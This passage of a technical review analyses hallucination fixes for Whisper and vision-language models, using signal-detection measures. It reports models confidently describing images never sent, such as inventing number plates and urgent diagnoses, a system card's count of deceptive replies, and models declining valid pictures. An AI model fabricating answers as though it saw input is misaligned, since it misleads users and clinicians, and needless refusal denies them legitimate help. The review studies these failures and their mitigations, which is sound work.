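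Barański and colleagues tested two other settings on files that combined speech with other sounds. The first makes Whisper skip silences longer than a chosen limit. With a limit of 20 seconds, the share of files with detected inventions fell from 21.3 to 14.6 per cent. The word error rate, which can exceed 100 per cent because it counts extra words, fell from 104.8 to 39.8 per cent. Missing words also raise the rate, so the setting must have removed far more invented text than speech. The second setting, beam size, is the number of candidate transcripts the decoder keeps at once. Raising it from one to five increased the share of files with detected inventions from 19.5 to 28.2 per cent.

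### Projecting decoder activations

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's own fix edits the numbers inside Whisper's decoder. They first ran Whisper on 1,200 clips of environmental sound and saved the hidden state, the list of numbers that one decoder layer passes to the next. Some of the clips had led to invented text and others had not. They paired clips from the two groups, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, to pick out the few directions in which the groups differed most. On new audio, the fix removes the part of the hidden state that lies along those directions:

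h_new = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the hidden state, the rows of B are the directions, and α sets how much of the component of h along these directions to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. The edit tends to raise the no-speech probability, so Whisper's filter rejects more clips. An always-on version edits every clip, while a gated version first runs Whisper normally and applies the edit only if the no-speech probability is at least a low threshold, such as 0.05 for large-v3.

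The table shows gated projection on Whisper-medium. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured the two error rates. The other figures are this report's calculations, which assume normal curves of equal width.

| Threshold | False alarms (%) | Misses (%) | d' | c | d' without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.89 | 10.91 | 3.13 | 0.33 | 3.53 |
| 0.5 | 3.78 | 9.01 | 3.12 | 0.22 | 3.52 |
| 0.6 | 5.09 | 7.03 | 3.11 | 0.08 | 3.53 |
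| 0.7 | 7.85 | 4.76 | 3.08 | −0.13 | 3.30 |

At the default threshold of 0.6, projection cut false alarms from 29.5 to 5.1 per cent but raised misses from 0.14 to 7.0 per cent. The criterion, c, rose by 1.3, while d' fell by 0.4 (95 per cent interval roughly 0.2 to 0.6). Projection therefore mainly made the model stricter, and it seems to have made it slightly worse at separating speech from noise. Unequal variance is unlikely to explain the fall in d', because the evidence often varies more for speech than for noise, and in that case a stricter criterion would have raised d'.

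The models with and without projection cannot be compared directly at the same false-alarm rate, because the lowest rate without projection was 13.1 per cent and the highest with it was 7.9 per cent. But if the unmodified model kept a d' of 3.53 under a stricter threshold, it would miss only 2.9 per cent of speech at a false-alarm rate of 5.1 per cent. With the flatter slope of 0.77 fitted to all four of its thresholds, it would miss 2.0 per cent. Tightening the threshold below 0.4 would probably have reduced false alarms as much as projection did, and lost less speech.

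This result is not surprising, because the fix finds its directions by comparing two groups of clips that both contain only noise. The directions therefore capture what makes Whisper write text for one noise and not for another. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used speech only later, to choose settings that did not damage its transcription too much.

Projection did slightly better on large-v3. The table's false-alarm rates are averages over three sound collections, and its miss rates are calculated over all 5,559 LibriSpeech test clips.

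| Version of large-v3 | False alarms (%) | Misses (%) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.23 | 0.02 | 3.53 | −1.70 |
| Gated projection | 4.09 | 2.09 | 3.77 | −0.15 |
| Always-on projection | 0.85 | 11.01 | 3.61 | 0.58 |

Again, c changes a lot and d' barely changes. The small gain from gated projection could easily be chance, because the unmodified model missed only one clip. With five misses, its d' would have been 3.16. The average also includes the suspicious false-alarm rate of 21.35 per cent on FSD50K. Without that collection, d' rises from 3.20 to 3.63. This is more encouraging, but it depends just as much on the one missed clip.

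Missed speech may still be recoverable. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping rejected segments and flagging them for a second transcription or human review. This would reduce the harm from each miss without making the recogniser more sensitive.

### Calm-Whisper and encoder steering

Wang and colleagues made Calm-Whisper by retraining only three attention heads in each decoder layer of large-v3. They had linked these heads to most of the invented output, and they trained them on 105 hours of noise and music with blank transcripts. After five passes through the data, the share of UrbanSound8K clips with any output fell from 99.97 to 15.51 per cent. The word error rate on LibriSpeech hardly changed, rising from 2.12 to 2.19 per cent on the easier set and from 4.07 to 4.13 per cent on the harder one.

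Retraining the whole decoder on the same audio produced a model that wrote text for only 0.01 per cent of the noise clips but had a word error rate of 100 per cent on speech. A ranking by invention rate alone would have placed this model above Calm-Whisper.

Wang and colleagues did not report a miss rate, but the word error rates limit how much speech Calm-Whisper can have dropped. Even if every error came from a dropped clip, only about 3.2 per cent of the speech would be missing, and d' would be about 2.9. If only the small rise in errors came from dropped clips, d' would be about 4.2. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's results give a d' of about 2.75 for the unmodified large-v3 on the same sounds (all the author's calculations). Calm-Whisper therefore probably improved discrimination, at least between city noise and audiobooks.

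Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala point out that gated projection had a much lower invention rate on these sounds, 2.74 per cent. But they did not count text that Whisper's no-speech filter rejected, whereas Wang and colleagues counted all output. Projection also had higher word error rates, 6.17 and 6.57 per cent.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) instead edited the numbers inside Whisper's encoder. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites these numbers as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. The entries often correspond to recognisable features of the sound, such as laughter. The team trained a classifier to find the 100 entries that best predicted a false detection of speech, shifted them in the opposite direction and converted the list back into encoder numbers. In Whisper's small model, the average false-alarm rate fell from 37 to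 11 per cent, while the word error rate rose from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent.

Tripling the shift almost eliminated false alarms, but the word error rate reached 98.4 per cent. The researchers had chosen to monitor word errors because steering hardly changed the no-speech probability on speech, so a miss rate based on that probability could have looked excellent while the transcripts were useless.

In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the encoder steering study discussed earlier, Aparin and colleagues changed ten entries in the last encoder layer of large-v3. This made the model much worse at transcribing Chinese, which English tests would not reveal. The invention rate on their full set of noise clips fell from 86.9 to 29.0 per cent, and the word error rate on LibriSpeech rose only from 2.1 to 2.4 per cent on the easier set and from 4.0 to 4.9 per cent on the harder one. But on two collections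 of Chinese speech, the character error rate rose from 9.3 to 42.9 per cent and from 10.5 to 39.3 per cent. They suggest that this happened partly because they had not trained the autoencoder on Chinese. The character error rate doesn't distinguish speech the model missed from speech it garbled.

### Phrase filters

A phrase filter deletes text that Whisper is known to invent. Barański and colleagues built theirs, the "bag of hallucinations", from Whisper's outputs in their tests on audio without speech. They kept phrases that appeared more than four times and were unlikely in ordinary English (a log-probability below −10 under a separate language model). After Whisper finishes a transcript, their program removes loops of repeated text and then deletes every phrase in the bag.

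A phrase filter uses the wording of the transcript as new evidence, whereas a stricter threshold adds none. The filter can improve discrimination when the recogniser invents a phrase much more often than people actually say it, as with "subtitles by the amara org community".

The bag leaves out "thank you" because people say it all the time, but leaving out such phrases limits how much invented text it can remove. In Barański and colleagues' tests, only four of the 15 most common outputs were unlikely enough in real speech to be included, and those four accounted for 14 per cent of inventions (author's calculation).

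In a test on speech combined with new sounds, the filter reduced detected inventions from 21.3 per cent of files to zero. This result is circular, because the team detected inventions by looking for loops and for phrases in the bag, which are what the filter removes. The word error rate is better evidence. It fell from 104.8 to 17.1 per cent, so the filter clearly removed a lot of invented text, much of it loops.

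Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala made a simpler filter that deleted only exact matches to 11 phrases, including "thank you" and "you". The average false-alarm rate for large-v3 fell only slightly, from 47.2 to 44.1 per cent. They gave no error rate on speech for this filter, so how often it would delete a "thank you" that someone had actually said is unknown.

A longer list catches more inventions but also removes more real speech. Zolkepli reports that on real clips in which a voice activity detector found no speech, 53.6 per cent of large-v3's outputs and 72.1 per cent of turbo's exactly matched an entry in the list of 40,891 phrases. But so did roughly 18 to 22 per cent of outputs for clips with speech. If we count those as lost hits and use 20 per cent for both models, the filter alone has a d' of about 0.9 for large-v3 and 1.4 for turbo (author's calculation). These values may be too low,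 because some of the matches on speech clips were probably inventions too. Zolkepli concludes that such a list works only "once the audio is already known to be blank".

Recognisers other than Whisper also invent text, even when the audio contains speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, asked ten annotators to mark invented text in seven recognisers' transcripts of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. Inventions common to many of the recognisers included "you", "thank you", "okay" and "good", which people also say on such calls. The team points out that researchers normally test fixes on audio without speech or on artificially damaged speech, not on natural recordings like these.

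They also trained a classifier to detect inventions from the numbers in three of large-v3's decoder layers, without using the words. It caught 58.5 per cent of the transcripts that contained inventions, and 53.9 per cent of the transcripts it flagged contained them. Its overall accuracy was 86.4 per cent. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the transcripts without inventions, which gives a d' of about 1.6 (author's calculation). A transcription service could use such a classifier to choose passages for a person to check, but automatically deleting the flagged transcripts would remove many correct ones.

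### Voice activity detectors

A voice activity detector can remove stretches without speech before the audio reaches Whisper. Invented text then appears only if the detector lets noise through and Whisper writes text for it. If these two mistakes were independent, the combined false-alarm rate would be the product of the separate rates. The hit rates would also multiply, because Whisper cannot transcribe speech that the detector has removed.

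This arrangement can raise d' because the detector is a separate program that adds evidence about whether anyone is speaking. The gain depends on the detector. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 61 per cent for Silero, a popular free detector, on the ESC-50 collection of environmental sounds, so up to 39 per cent of the clips could get past it.

Barański and colleagues compared Silero with an older detector, WebRTC, on their files of speech combined with other sounds. The word error rate was 104.8 per cent with no detector, 68.3 per cent with WebRTC and 8.0 per cent with Silero. Adding the phrase filter after Silero lowered it to 6.5 per cent, so at least some of the errors left after Silero were inventions it had let through.

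WhisperX, a program that combines Whisper with a voice activity detector, had the best results in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's comparison. Its average false-alarm rate was 5.24 per cent, compared with 47.23 per cent for the unmodified large-v3, and its miss rate on LibriSpeech was zero. With the log-linear correction, d' rises from 3.53 for large-v3 to 5.37 for WhisperX (author's calculation). On these figures both errors fell, although large-v3 had missed only one clip.

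The miss rate of zero needs checking, however, because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala define a miss as a clip that Whisper's no-speech filter rejects. WhisperX's detector runs before that filter, so speech that it cuts out may not count. WhisperX's word error rates of 2.67 and 4.74 per cent are a better guide, because a dropped word counts as an error whichever stage drops it. In the worst case, where every error is dropped speech, about 3.8 per cent of the speech would be missing and d' would be 3.40, slightly below the unmodified model's. But many of the errors must be misrecognised words, and the unmodified model had higher error rates, at 4.07 and 5.87 per cent. WhisperX therefore very probably improved discrimination on this test.

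Audiobook readers speak clearly, so their speech is easy for a voice activity detector to pick out. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested dictation systems on messages that one speaker read in a quiet room, with a fan on or in a whisper. On 16 whispered messages, Whisper's word error rate was 10.1 per cent when the detector Silero only divided the recording and Whisper received all of the audio. The rate rose to 51.4 per cent when Silero also dropped anything it classified as silence.

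A similar problem appeared with Qwen3-ASR. It left out 32 per cent of the whispered words when used with the team's usual voice activity detector, and 6 per cent after the team made the detector less strict. A voice activity detector also has a criterion, and the default may be too strict for a quiet speaker.

This problem does not show up in results for ordinary speech. Zoom's recogniser and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same word error rate on messages read in a quiet room, 7.4 and 7.3 per cent. On whispered messages, Zoom's rate was 34.7 per cent, mostly because its system left out 28 per cent of the words, while GPT-Live-Transcribe's was 8.8 per cent. Mansoor and colleagues could not tell whether a detector or the recogniser was responsible, because they had no access to Zoom's system. They repeated the test with recordings of 107 other speakers. Four systems, including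 Zoom's, left out between 7 and 31 per cent of whispered words, while six others left out under 2 per cent.

### Training on silence and on speech

Developers can also train an existing recogniser further, or fine-tune it, on audio without speech paired with blank transcripts, so that it learns to write nothing when no one is speaking. The developer Mesolitica included a large amount of such audio when it adapted Whisper to Malay. Zolkepli compared Mesolitica's models with the originals and found that, on environmental sounds, its version of turbo wrote words for 9.3 per cent of clips, compared with 80.7 per cent for the original turbo. But it recovered only 41.1 per cent of spoken phrases, compared with 68.0 per cent for the original, and wrote nothing for 58 per cent of clips in which someone repeated a word or syllable.

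Zolkepli concludes that the model had learned a general bias against writing anything. That fits the missing repetitions but can't be the whole explanation. On FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in many languages, the model's character error rate was 126 per cent for the typical language. A program that wrote nothing would score 100 per cent, so the model must have written a lot of wrong text. Many of the lost phrases were in languages other than Malay, and the adaptation may have damaged the model's ability to transcribe those languages.

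On Malaysian speech, the adapted turbo had a word error rate of 60.7 per cent, nearly twice turbo's 31.8. Most of the difference came from the roughly 1 per cent of clips in which it got stuck in a loop. Without those clips, its rate was 33.9 per cent. The adapted model may therefore be a reasonable choice for Malay if another program catches the loops.

Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 66 times, in 33 matched pairs, to test whether a model could learn to write nothing for empty clips without losing speech. Both models in a pair used the same method and settings. One learned from 36,183 clips, of which 77 per cent were empty and the rest contained speech, mainly Malay. The other learned from the same clips plus 22,845 in which synthetic voices spoke phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The second model therefore had examples in which "thanks for watching" was spoken and should be transcribed,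 as well as examples of noise for which it should write nothing.

The models trained mostly on empty audio wrote words for slightly fewer voice-free clips and became much worse at recovering phrases. Among those whose English word error rate stayed at or below 4 per cent, the share of voice-free clips that produced words fell from 99.9 per cent to between 80 and 98 per cent, and phrase recovery fell from 69.8 per cent to between 54 and 60 per cent.

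Adding the spoken phrases lowered invention in 31 of the 33 pairs and raised phrase recovery in 32. The median changes were a fall of 11.8 percentage points in invention and a rise of 18.6 points in recovery. Every model was trained on 16,000 clips, so those trained with the spoken phrases received only about 7,500 empty clips, compared with about 12,300 for the others (author's calculation). They invented less text despite training on fewer empty clips, which suggests that they had learned to distinguish speech from noise better.

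The table shows the original model and the two pairs in which the model without the spoken phrases was quieter. The pairs differ in rank, which sets the size of the small matrices that the method adds to the model and trains. All figures are percentages. The last column shows the average character error rate over 58 languages in FLEURS.

| Model | Words on voice-free clips | Phrases recovered | English word errors | Character errors, 58 languages |
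|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9 | 69.8 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| Rank 64, without phrases | 15.0 | 51.1 | 4.1 | 68.0 |
| Rank 64, with phrases | 47.8 | 82.7 | 4.1 | 39.8 |
| Rank 128, without phrases | 7.1 | 29.2 | 11.3 | 83.9 |
| Rank 128, with phrases | 24.1 | 81.6 | 4.7 | 46.4 |

Randomly discarding transcripts gives a baseline for judging the quieter models. If 38 per cent of the transcripts from the rank-128 model trained with phrases were discarded at random, it would write words for 15.0 per cent of voice-free clips and recover 50.8 per cent of phrases (author's calculation). The rank-64 model trained without phrases has almost exactly the same result.

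Zolkepli chose the rank-64 model with phrases as the best of the 66. It wrote words for only one of the 42 room-tone clips, down from 26. It invents less text than the original and recovers more phrases, so it passes the first test of the decision rule when phrase recovery replaces the hit rate. The rank-128 model with phrases is a serious rival because it invents text half as often and recovers nearly as many phrases, but it makes more errors in ordinary speech.

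All the fine-tuned models did worse than the original in languages other than English. The best model's average character error rate rose from 30.5 to 39.8 per cent, and none of the fine-tuned models got below 38.1 per cent. The decline was hard to see in English, where most of the models stayed within half a percentage point of the original's word error rate. Zolkepli does not know whether longer training would restore accuracy in the other languages.

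Some of the gain in phrase recovery may also be specific to the test, which used the same kinds of synthetic voices as the training. Phrase recovery also differs from a hit rate, because a model can respond to speech but garble the phrase. Each of the 66 models produced output for at least 99.4 per cent of the clips containing repeated speech. This suggests that the models trained mostly on empty audio may have garbled many of the lost phrases instead of ignoring them. All of the models had trained on similar clips, though, so they could still miss other kinds of speech.

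It is also unclear whether the particular phrases matter. Adding them reduced the share of empty clips from 77 to 47 per cent, and adding any other speech would have done the same. Zolkepli regards this reduction as part of how the phrases work. Replacing them with an equal number of ordinary sentences would show whether the data must include people really saying "thanks for watching".

Which layers were trained also mattered. When the spoken phrases were included, training the encoder's and decoder's feed-forward layers (which process each position separately) as well as the attention layers lowered invention in all 15 matched comparisons. Without the phrases, it did so in only seven of 15. Wang and colleagues, however, cut invention sharply by training only attention heads. They used different noise, longer training and no speech, so the two results are hard to reconcile without a direct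 comparison.

Fine-tuning may also help when invented words appear alongside real speech. In *HALAS*, Barański and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, a fine-tuned version of large-v2. Annotators found inventions in 21.4 per cent of its transcripts and 43.8 per cent of large-v2's. The word error rates were 41.1 and 74.2 per cent respectively. These rates are high because the team picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed. The lower word error rate makes it unlikely that CrisperWhisper was simply outputting fewer words overall. But fewer invented words would by themselves lower that rate, so a count of omitted words is still needed.

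## Missing, blank and wrong images

Image models can receive more kinds of null input than speech recognisers. A user may forget to attach the picture, a fault may turn it into a black rectangle, or a clerk may upload another patient's X-ray. The wrong X-ray is detailed but contains no information about the intended patient, so it is a noise trial for a question about that patient. The models in this section are vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text. An encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a small network called the projector converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside the question.

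### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) sent models 200 questions about pictures, on 20 subjects from brain scans to number plates, without attaching the pictures. It counted a reply as a mirage if the model answered as though the picture were there and showed no sign of doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

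Most of the models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time when told to base their statements on the visual evidence, an instruction testers often use. Stating the number of attachments had a similar effect. The companies' chat apps detected a missing picture more often than the same models did when other software called them directly, but adding a line claiming there was one attachment removed most of this advantage.

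When asked to diagnose medical images that were not attached, Gemini 3 Pro invented diseases more often than it answered "normal". Asadi and colleagues asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" was still among the most common single answers. Many of the diseases, such as melanoma and a severe type of heart attack, would need urgent treatment. The prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, so the experiment is better evidence of what the model invents than of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

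Every trial in these tests was a noise trial, so they give a false-alarm rate but no hit rate. A missing attachment should be easy to detect because the model receives no image data. A liberal criterion is therefore a more likely explanation for the false alarms than low sensitivity, but the tests cannot confirm it.

### Why accuracy hides the failure

An ordinary benchmark gives a model no marks for declining to answer when the picture is missing, but a model that invents a picture may well pick the right option. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the pictures. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the image models they compared it with, and radiologists by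 more than 10 per cent on average. It must have relied on patterns in the wording of the questions and options.

Some of the accuracy that models retain without pictures comes from lucky guesses. If a model scores 80 per cent on yes/no questions with pictures and 60 per cent without, it has kept three-quarters of its accuracy but is only ten points above chance. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) put 4,751 questions to five models without the pictures. At least one of the five was right on 61 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, but five models guessing at random would have reached about 70 per cent. On open-ended questions, where a blind guess rarely succeeds, at least one was right 17.5 per cent of the time.

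The same problem affects B-Clean, a method that Asadi and colleagues propose for repairing benchmarks. B-Clean removes every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without the picture. With three models, it removed 74 to 77 per cent of the questions in three benchmarks. If all three models had guessed at random, it would have removed 49 to 58 per cent, depending on the number of options (author's calculation). Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

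Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. In one, the prompt contained the usual question and didn't mention that the image was missing. In the other, it said the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the instruction to guess on all three benchmarks, and in 23 of the 30 subjects on one of them. The researchers infer that telling the model the image is missing puts it into a more conservative regime, in which it uses only what the question openly supports, whereas otherwise it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark.

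A model that was more conservative in the detection-theory sense would decline to answer more often. The drop in accuracy does not show that GPT-5.1 declined more often, because the benchmark prompts required exactly one answer. It may have chosen worse answers instead. Counting refusals under both prompts would show which happened. Either way, a benchmark designer who asks a model to guess in order to find questions answerable without pictures will probably miss some.

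### Tests of newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) had already reported a large improvement on missing images. When charts were removed from questions about them, 9 per cent of replies from GPT-5's reasoning version were deceptive, compared with 87 per cent for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI had trained the new model on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. This improvement is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results in *Mirage*, but the two tests used different questions and scoring, and OpenAI's test closely resembled the training. OpenAI also did not report how often the models refused needlessly when the charts were present, so we can't tell whether the new model became better at recognising missing charts or only more cautious.

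*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Each question appeared with its own picture (the valid trial), a wrong picture from the same subject area, a wrong picture from another area and a black image. One prompt contained only the question, and another also required the model to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank. The paper's mirage rate is a share of all trials, a quarter of which are valid, so the table multiplies it by 4/3 to give the false-alarm rate. All figures are percentages.

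| Model | False alarms, plain question | False alarms, with classification | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76 | 15 | 87.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92 | 16 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 24 | 81.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 100 | 12 | 47.7 |
| BLIP2 | 100 | 100 | 25.0 |

For the first three models, almost all the classification errors were false alarms. The remaining errors were so few that each model must have accepted at least 96 per cent of the valid pictures, with a d' of at least about 2.8 (author's calculation). These models can tell valid pictures from invalid ones fairly well when a prompt asks them to, yet they answer most plain questions whether or not the picture is valid. Scoring explains part of the gap, because Miah and colleagues counted any plain reply that expressed no uncertainty as a mirage, even if it accurately described the wrong picture.

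Phi-3.5-Vision has the lowest false-alarm rate in the table because it labeled nearly every picture unrelated. BLIP2 labeled every picture related, so its d' is 0.

Empty replies can also look like caution. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the pictures, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79 per cent of the questions, but it also returned nothing for 38 per cent with the pictures attached, possibly because of a tight limit on output length. Ahmed and colleagues did not count the empty replies as abstentions.

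### Why ordinary training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. For each question Q with picture V and correct answer A, training reduces the loss −log p(A | Q, V), which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The lowest average loss that a model can reach by using the picture is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and picture are known. A model that ignores the picture can reach H(A | Q). The difference between them is

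H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

A model that ignores the picture loses the information that the picture adds to the question. Suppose the answer to one type of question is "yes" 90 per cent of the time, and the picture always shows the correct answer. The model then loses only 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally likely (author's example). When the wording of the questions is enough to predict most answers, training does little to favour a model that uses the picture.

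Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures. The loss therefore places no constraint on what the model does when it receives one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model behaves as if it averaged over the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

p(a | q, no picture) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q)

The sum runs over possible pictures v, and p̂(v | q) is how likely each one is given the question, based on the training data. People tend to photograph and publish moles that worry them, so the most likely picture for a question about a mole shows something wrong. This would explain the lean towards disease. This explanation assumes that models generalise by averaging over pictures in this way, and other explanations are possible.

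Their training experiments support the broader point about missing examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on questions with valid pictures only. Its accuracy on valid pictures rose from 49 to 56 per cent, but its mirage rate on blank and wrong pictures rose from 45 to 96 per cent. Adding blank pictures, with a refusal as the correct reply, eliminated mirages on blank pictures, but the rate on wrong ones was still 92 per cent. When the model was taught to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures, the overall mirage rate was still 77 per cent. The model apparently has to learn that whether to refuse depends on the picture.

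### Four versions of every question

The training method that Ahmed and colleagues propose, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), has two stages. The first trains only the projector. It compares the question with five candidate pictures, of which one is correct, and calculates a similarity score s for each. Training minimises

−log [exp(s₀ / 0.2) / Σ exp(sₖ / 0.2)]

where s₀ is the score of the correct picture and the sum covers all five. The loss falls as the correct picture's score rises above the others.

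The second stage trains small matrices added to the language model. It uses 3,000 questions, each in four roles:

- **Real:** the correct picture, with the correct answer as the target.
- **Blank:** a black image, with a sentence that declines to answer because the image is blank.
- **In-domain:** a wrong picture from the same subject area, such as another chest X-ray, with a sentence that declines because it does not show what the question asks about.
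- **Out-of-domain:** a wrong picture from a different area, with the same sentence as for in-domain pictures.

Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten models, three of them more than once with different random seeds, and tested the resulting 15 versions on 1,000 new questions in all four roles. The original models produced mirages on 45 to 88 per cent of the invalid pictures, and the trained versions on 3 to 18 per cent. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, the mirage rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B also fell, from 38 to 5 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 57 per cent.

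The second stage seems to produce most of the improvement. After the first stage alone, the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45 to 73 per cent. In the two runs with published figures, the second stage alone did at least as well as both stages together. Its d' was 2.3 against 2.1 in one run and 3.0 against 2.7 in the other (author's calculation from rates pooled over the three invalid roles).

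Ahmed and colleagues prove that a contrast between pictures can rule out models that ignore the pictures, but the proof covers a version of the contrast based on answer probabilities. When they trained a model with that version, its mirage rate stayed close to the original model's. The first stage of TIDE uses similarity scores instead, which the proof does not cover, and this weakens the link between the theory and the results.

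### Better discrimination or more caution

TIDE also made models decline valid pictures more often. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's false abstention rate (the miss rate) rose from 2.6 to 14.8 per cent, averaged over four training runs. The table combines these miss rates with the false-alarm rates for each kind of invalid picture. The d' and c values are the author's own calculations and assume normal curves of equal width.

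| Invalid picture | False alarms before (%) | False alarms after (%) | d' before | d' after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9 | 0.4 | 1.30 | 3.70 | −1.29 | 0.80 |
| Out-of-domain | 23.7 | 3.5 | 2.66 | 2.86 | −0.61 | 0.38 |
| In-domain | 37.5 | 24.4 | 2.26 | 1.74 | −0.81 | −0.18 |

If TIDE had only made the model's threshold stricter, the higher miss rate would imply false-alarm rates of about 40 per cent for blank pictures, 5 per cent for out-of-domain pictures and 11 per cent for in-domain ones. The actual rate for blank pictures was far lower, so the model's sensitivity clearly improved there. The rate for out-of-domain pictures was close to the predicted one. The rate for in-domain pictures was higher than predicted, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

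The separate training runs suggest a milder interpretation. The table gives the in-domain results for each run, with d' and c again calculated for this report.

| Model | Misses (%) | In-domain false alarms (%) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6 | 37.5 | 2.26 | −0.81 |
| Run 0 | 3.5 | 35.4 | 2.19 | −0.72 |
| Run 3 | 7.1 | 30.9 | 1.97 | −0.48 |
| Run 1 | 23.8 | 15.5 | 1.73 | 0.15 |
| Run 2 | 25.0 | 15.8 | 1.68 | 0.16 |

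Stricter runs have a lower d'. A single ROC curve would produce this pattern if the evidence varied more across in-domain wrong pictures than across valid ones. That is plausible, since one wrong picture may be an obviously different document and another a nearly identical X-ray. On a z-ROC plot, the four trained versions lie close to a line with a slope of 1.7. At the original model's false-alarm rate of 37.5 per cent, the line predicts a miss rate of about 3.3 per cent, close to the original's 2.6. On this test, TIDE therefore seems to have changed the criterion for in-domain pictures and left discrimination roughly unchanged.

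Ahmed and colleagues also moved the threshold directly. Both of TIDE's refusal sentences begin with the same token, so adding a fixed amount to that token's raw score (its logit) before the model writes its first word makes a refusal more or less likely without changing the rest of the model. They tried this on runs 0 and 2 with a separate set of 500 questions. Without the adjustment, the runs had mirage rates of 14.1 and 6.0 per cent over all invalid pictures, a gap of 8.1 points. At equal rates of false abstention, the gap shrank to between 0.3 and 2.7 points, so most of the difference between the runs was a difference in criterion.

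The adjustment also confirms that d' is unreliable for in-domain pictures. In run 2, moving only the threshold lowered false abstention from 29.2 to 10.0 per cent and raised in-domain false alarms from 16.4 to 27.0 per cent. It also raised d' from 1.53 to 1.89 (author's calculation), although d' should not depend on the threshold.

In a swap test of the original model, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the correct picture with a wrong one from the same domain. The model gave a different answer to 87 per cent of the questions but switched to declining for only 1 per cent. The choice of picture therefore had little effect on whether the model answered, although it clearly affected the content of the answers.

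### Comparing TIDE with separate detectors

A developer could leave the model unchanged and put a detector in front of it. Ahmed and colleagues tested a detector based on SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match. The detector rejects a picture that matches the question too weakly. For each trained model, they set the detector's threshold so that the original model with the detector declined about as many valid pictures as the trained model did.

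On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the detector did about as well as TIDE. Its mirage rate was higher than in one of the four TIDE runs (16.7 against 14.4 per cent), lower than in another (10.5 against 12.1) and about the same as in the other two. TIDE did better on most of the other models. On InternVL3.5-8B, its mirage rate was 16.5 per cent, against 32.5 per cent for the detector. Over the 13 versions that allowed a fair comparison, TIDE had the lower rate on nine and the detector on one, with three ties. Because false abstention was equal, these gaps reflect better discrimination by the whole system. They may understate TIDE's advantage, since the researchers chose the detector's threshold on the test questions.

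Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a good model to pair with a detector because it already produced fewer mirages than the other models. When the detector misses a wrong picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B may still detect the problem, which most of the other models rarely do.

TIDE also kept more correct answers on valid pictures. In run 1, for example, at the same false-abstention rate, accuracy was 46 per cent with TIDE and 36 per cent with the detector. Some of this advantage is probably unrelated to detecting invalid pictures, because fine-tuning on valid pictures alone had raised accuracy by seven points.

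Instructions worked less well than either method. Telling the original model to abstain when necessary gave a mirage rate of 7.0 per cent and false abstention of 38.0 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent and no more than 30 per cent for the SigLIP detector.

Miah and colleagues built TC-LIA, a more elaborate detector based on CLIP, another model that matches pictures with text. CLIP processes a picture in small patches through a series of layers. TC-LIA compares the question with the ten best-matching patches at each layer. If the picture is relevant, the match tends to strengthen in the later layers. The final score is a weighted sum of the overall match at the end (50 per cent), the patch match in later layers (25 per cent), the gain from early to late layers (15 per cent) and the slope of the rise (10 per cent).

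TC-LIA's score, with a simple check for blank images added, ranked a valid picture above a wrong one 90.5 per cent of the time when the wrong picture was out-of-domain, and 74.0 per cent when it was in-domain. The simpler SigLIP match did better on both, at 93.8 and 79.0 per cent. For in-domain pictures from one collection of chest X-rays, TC-LIA's score was no better than chance (49.7 per cent).

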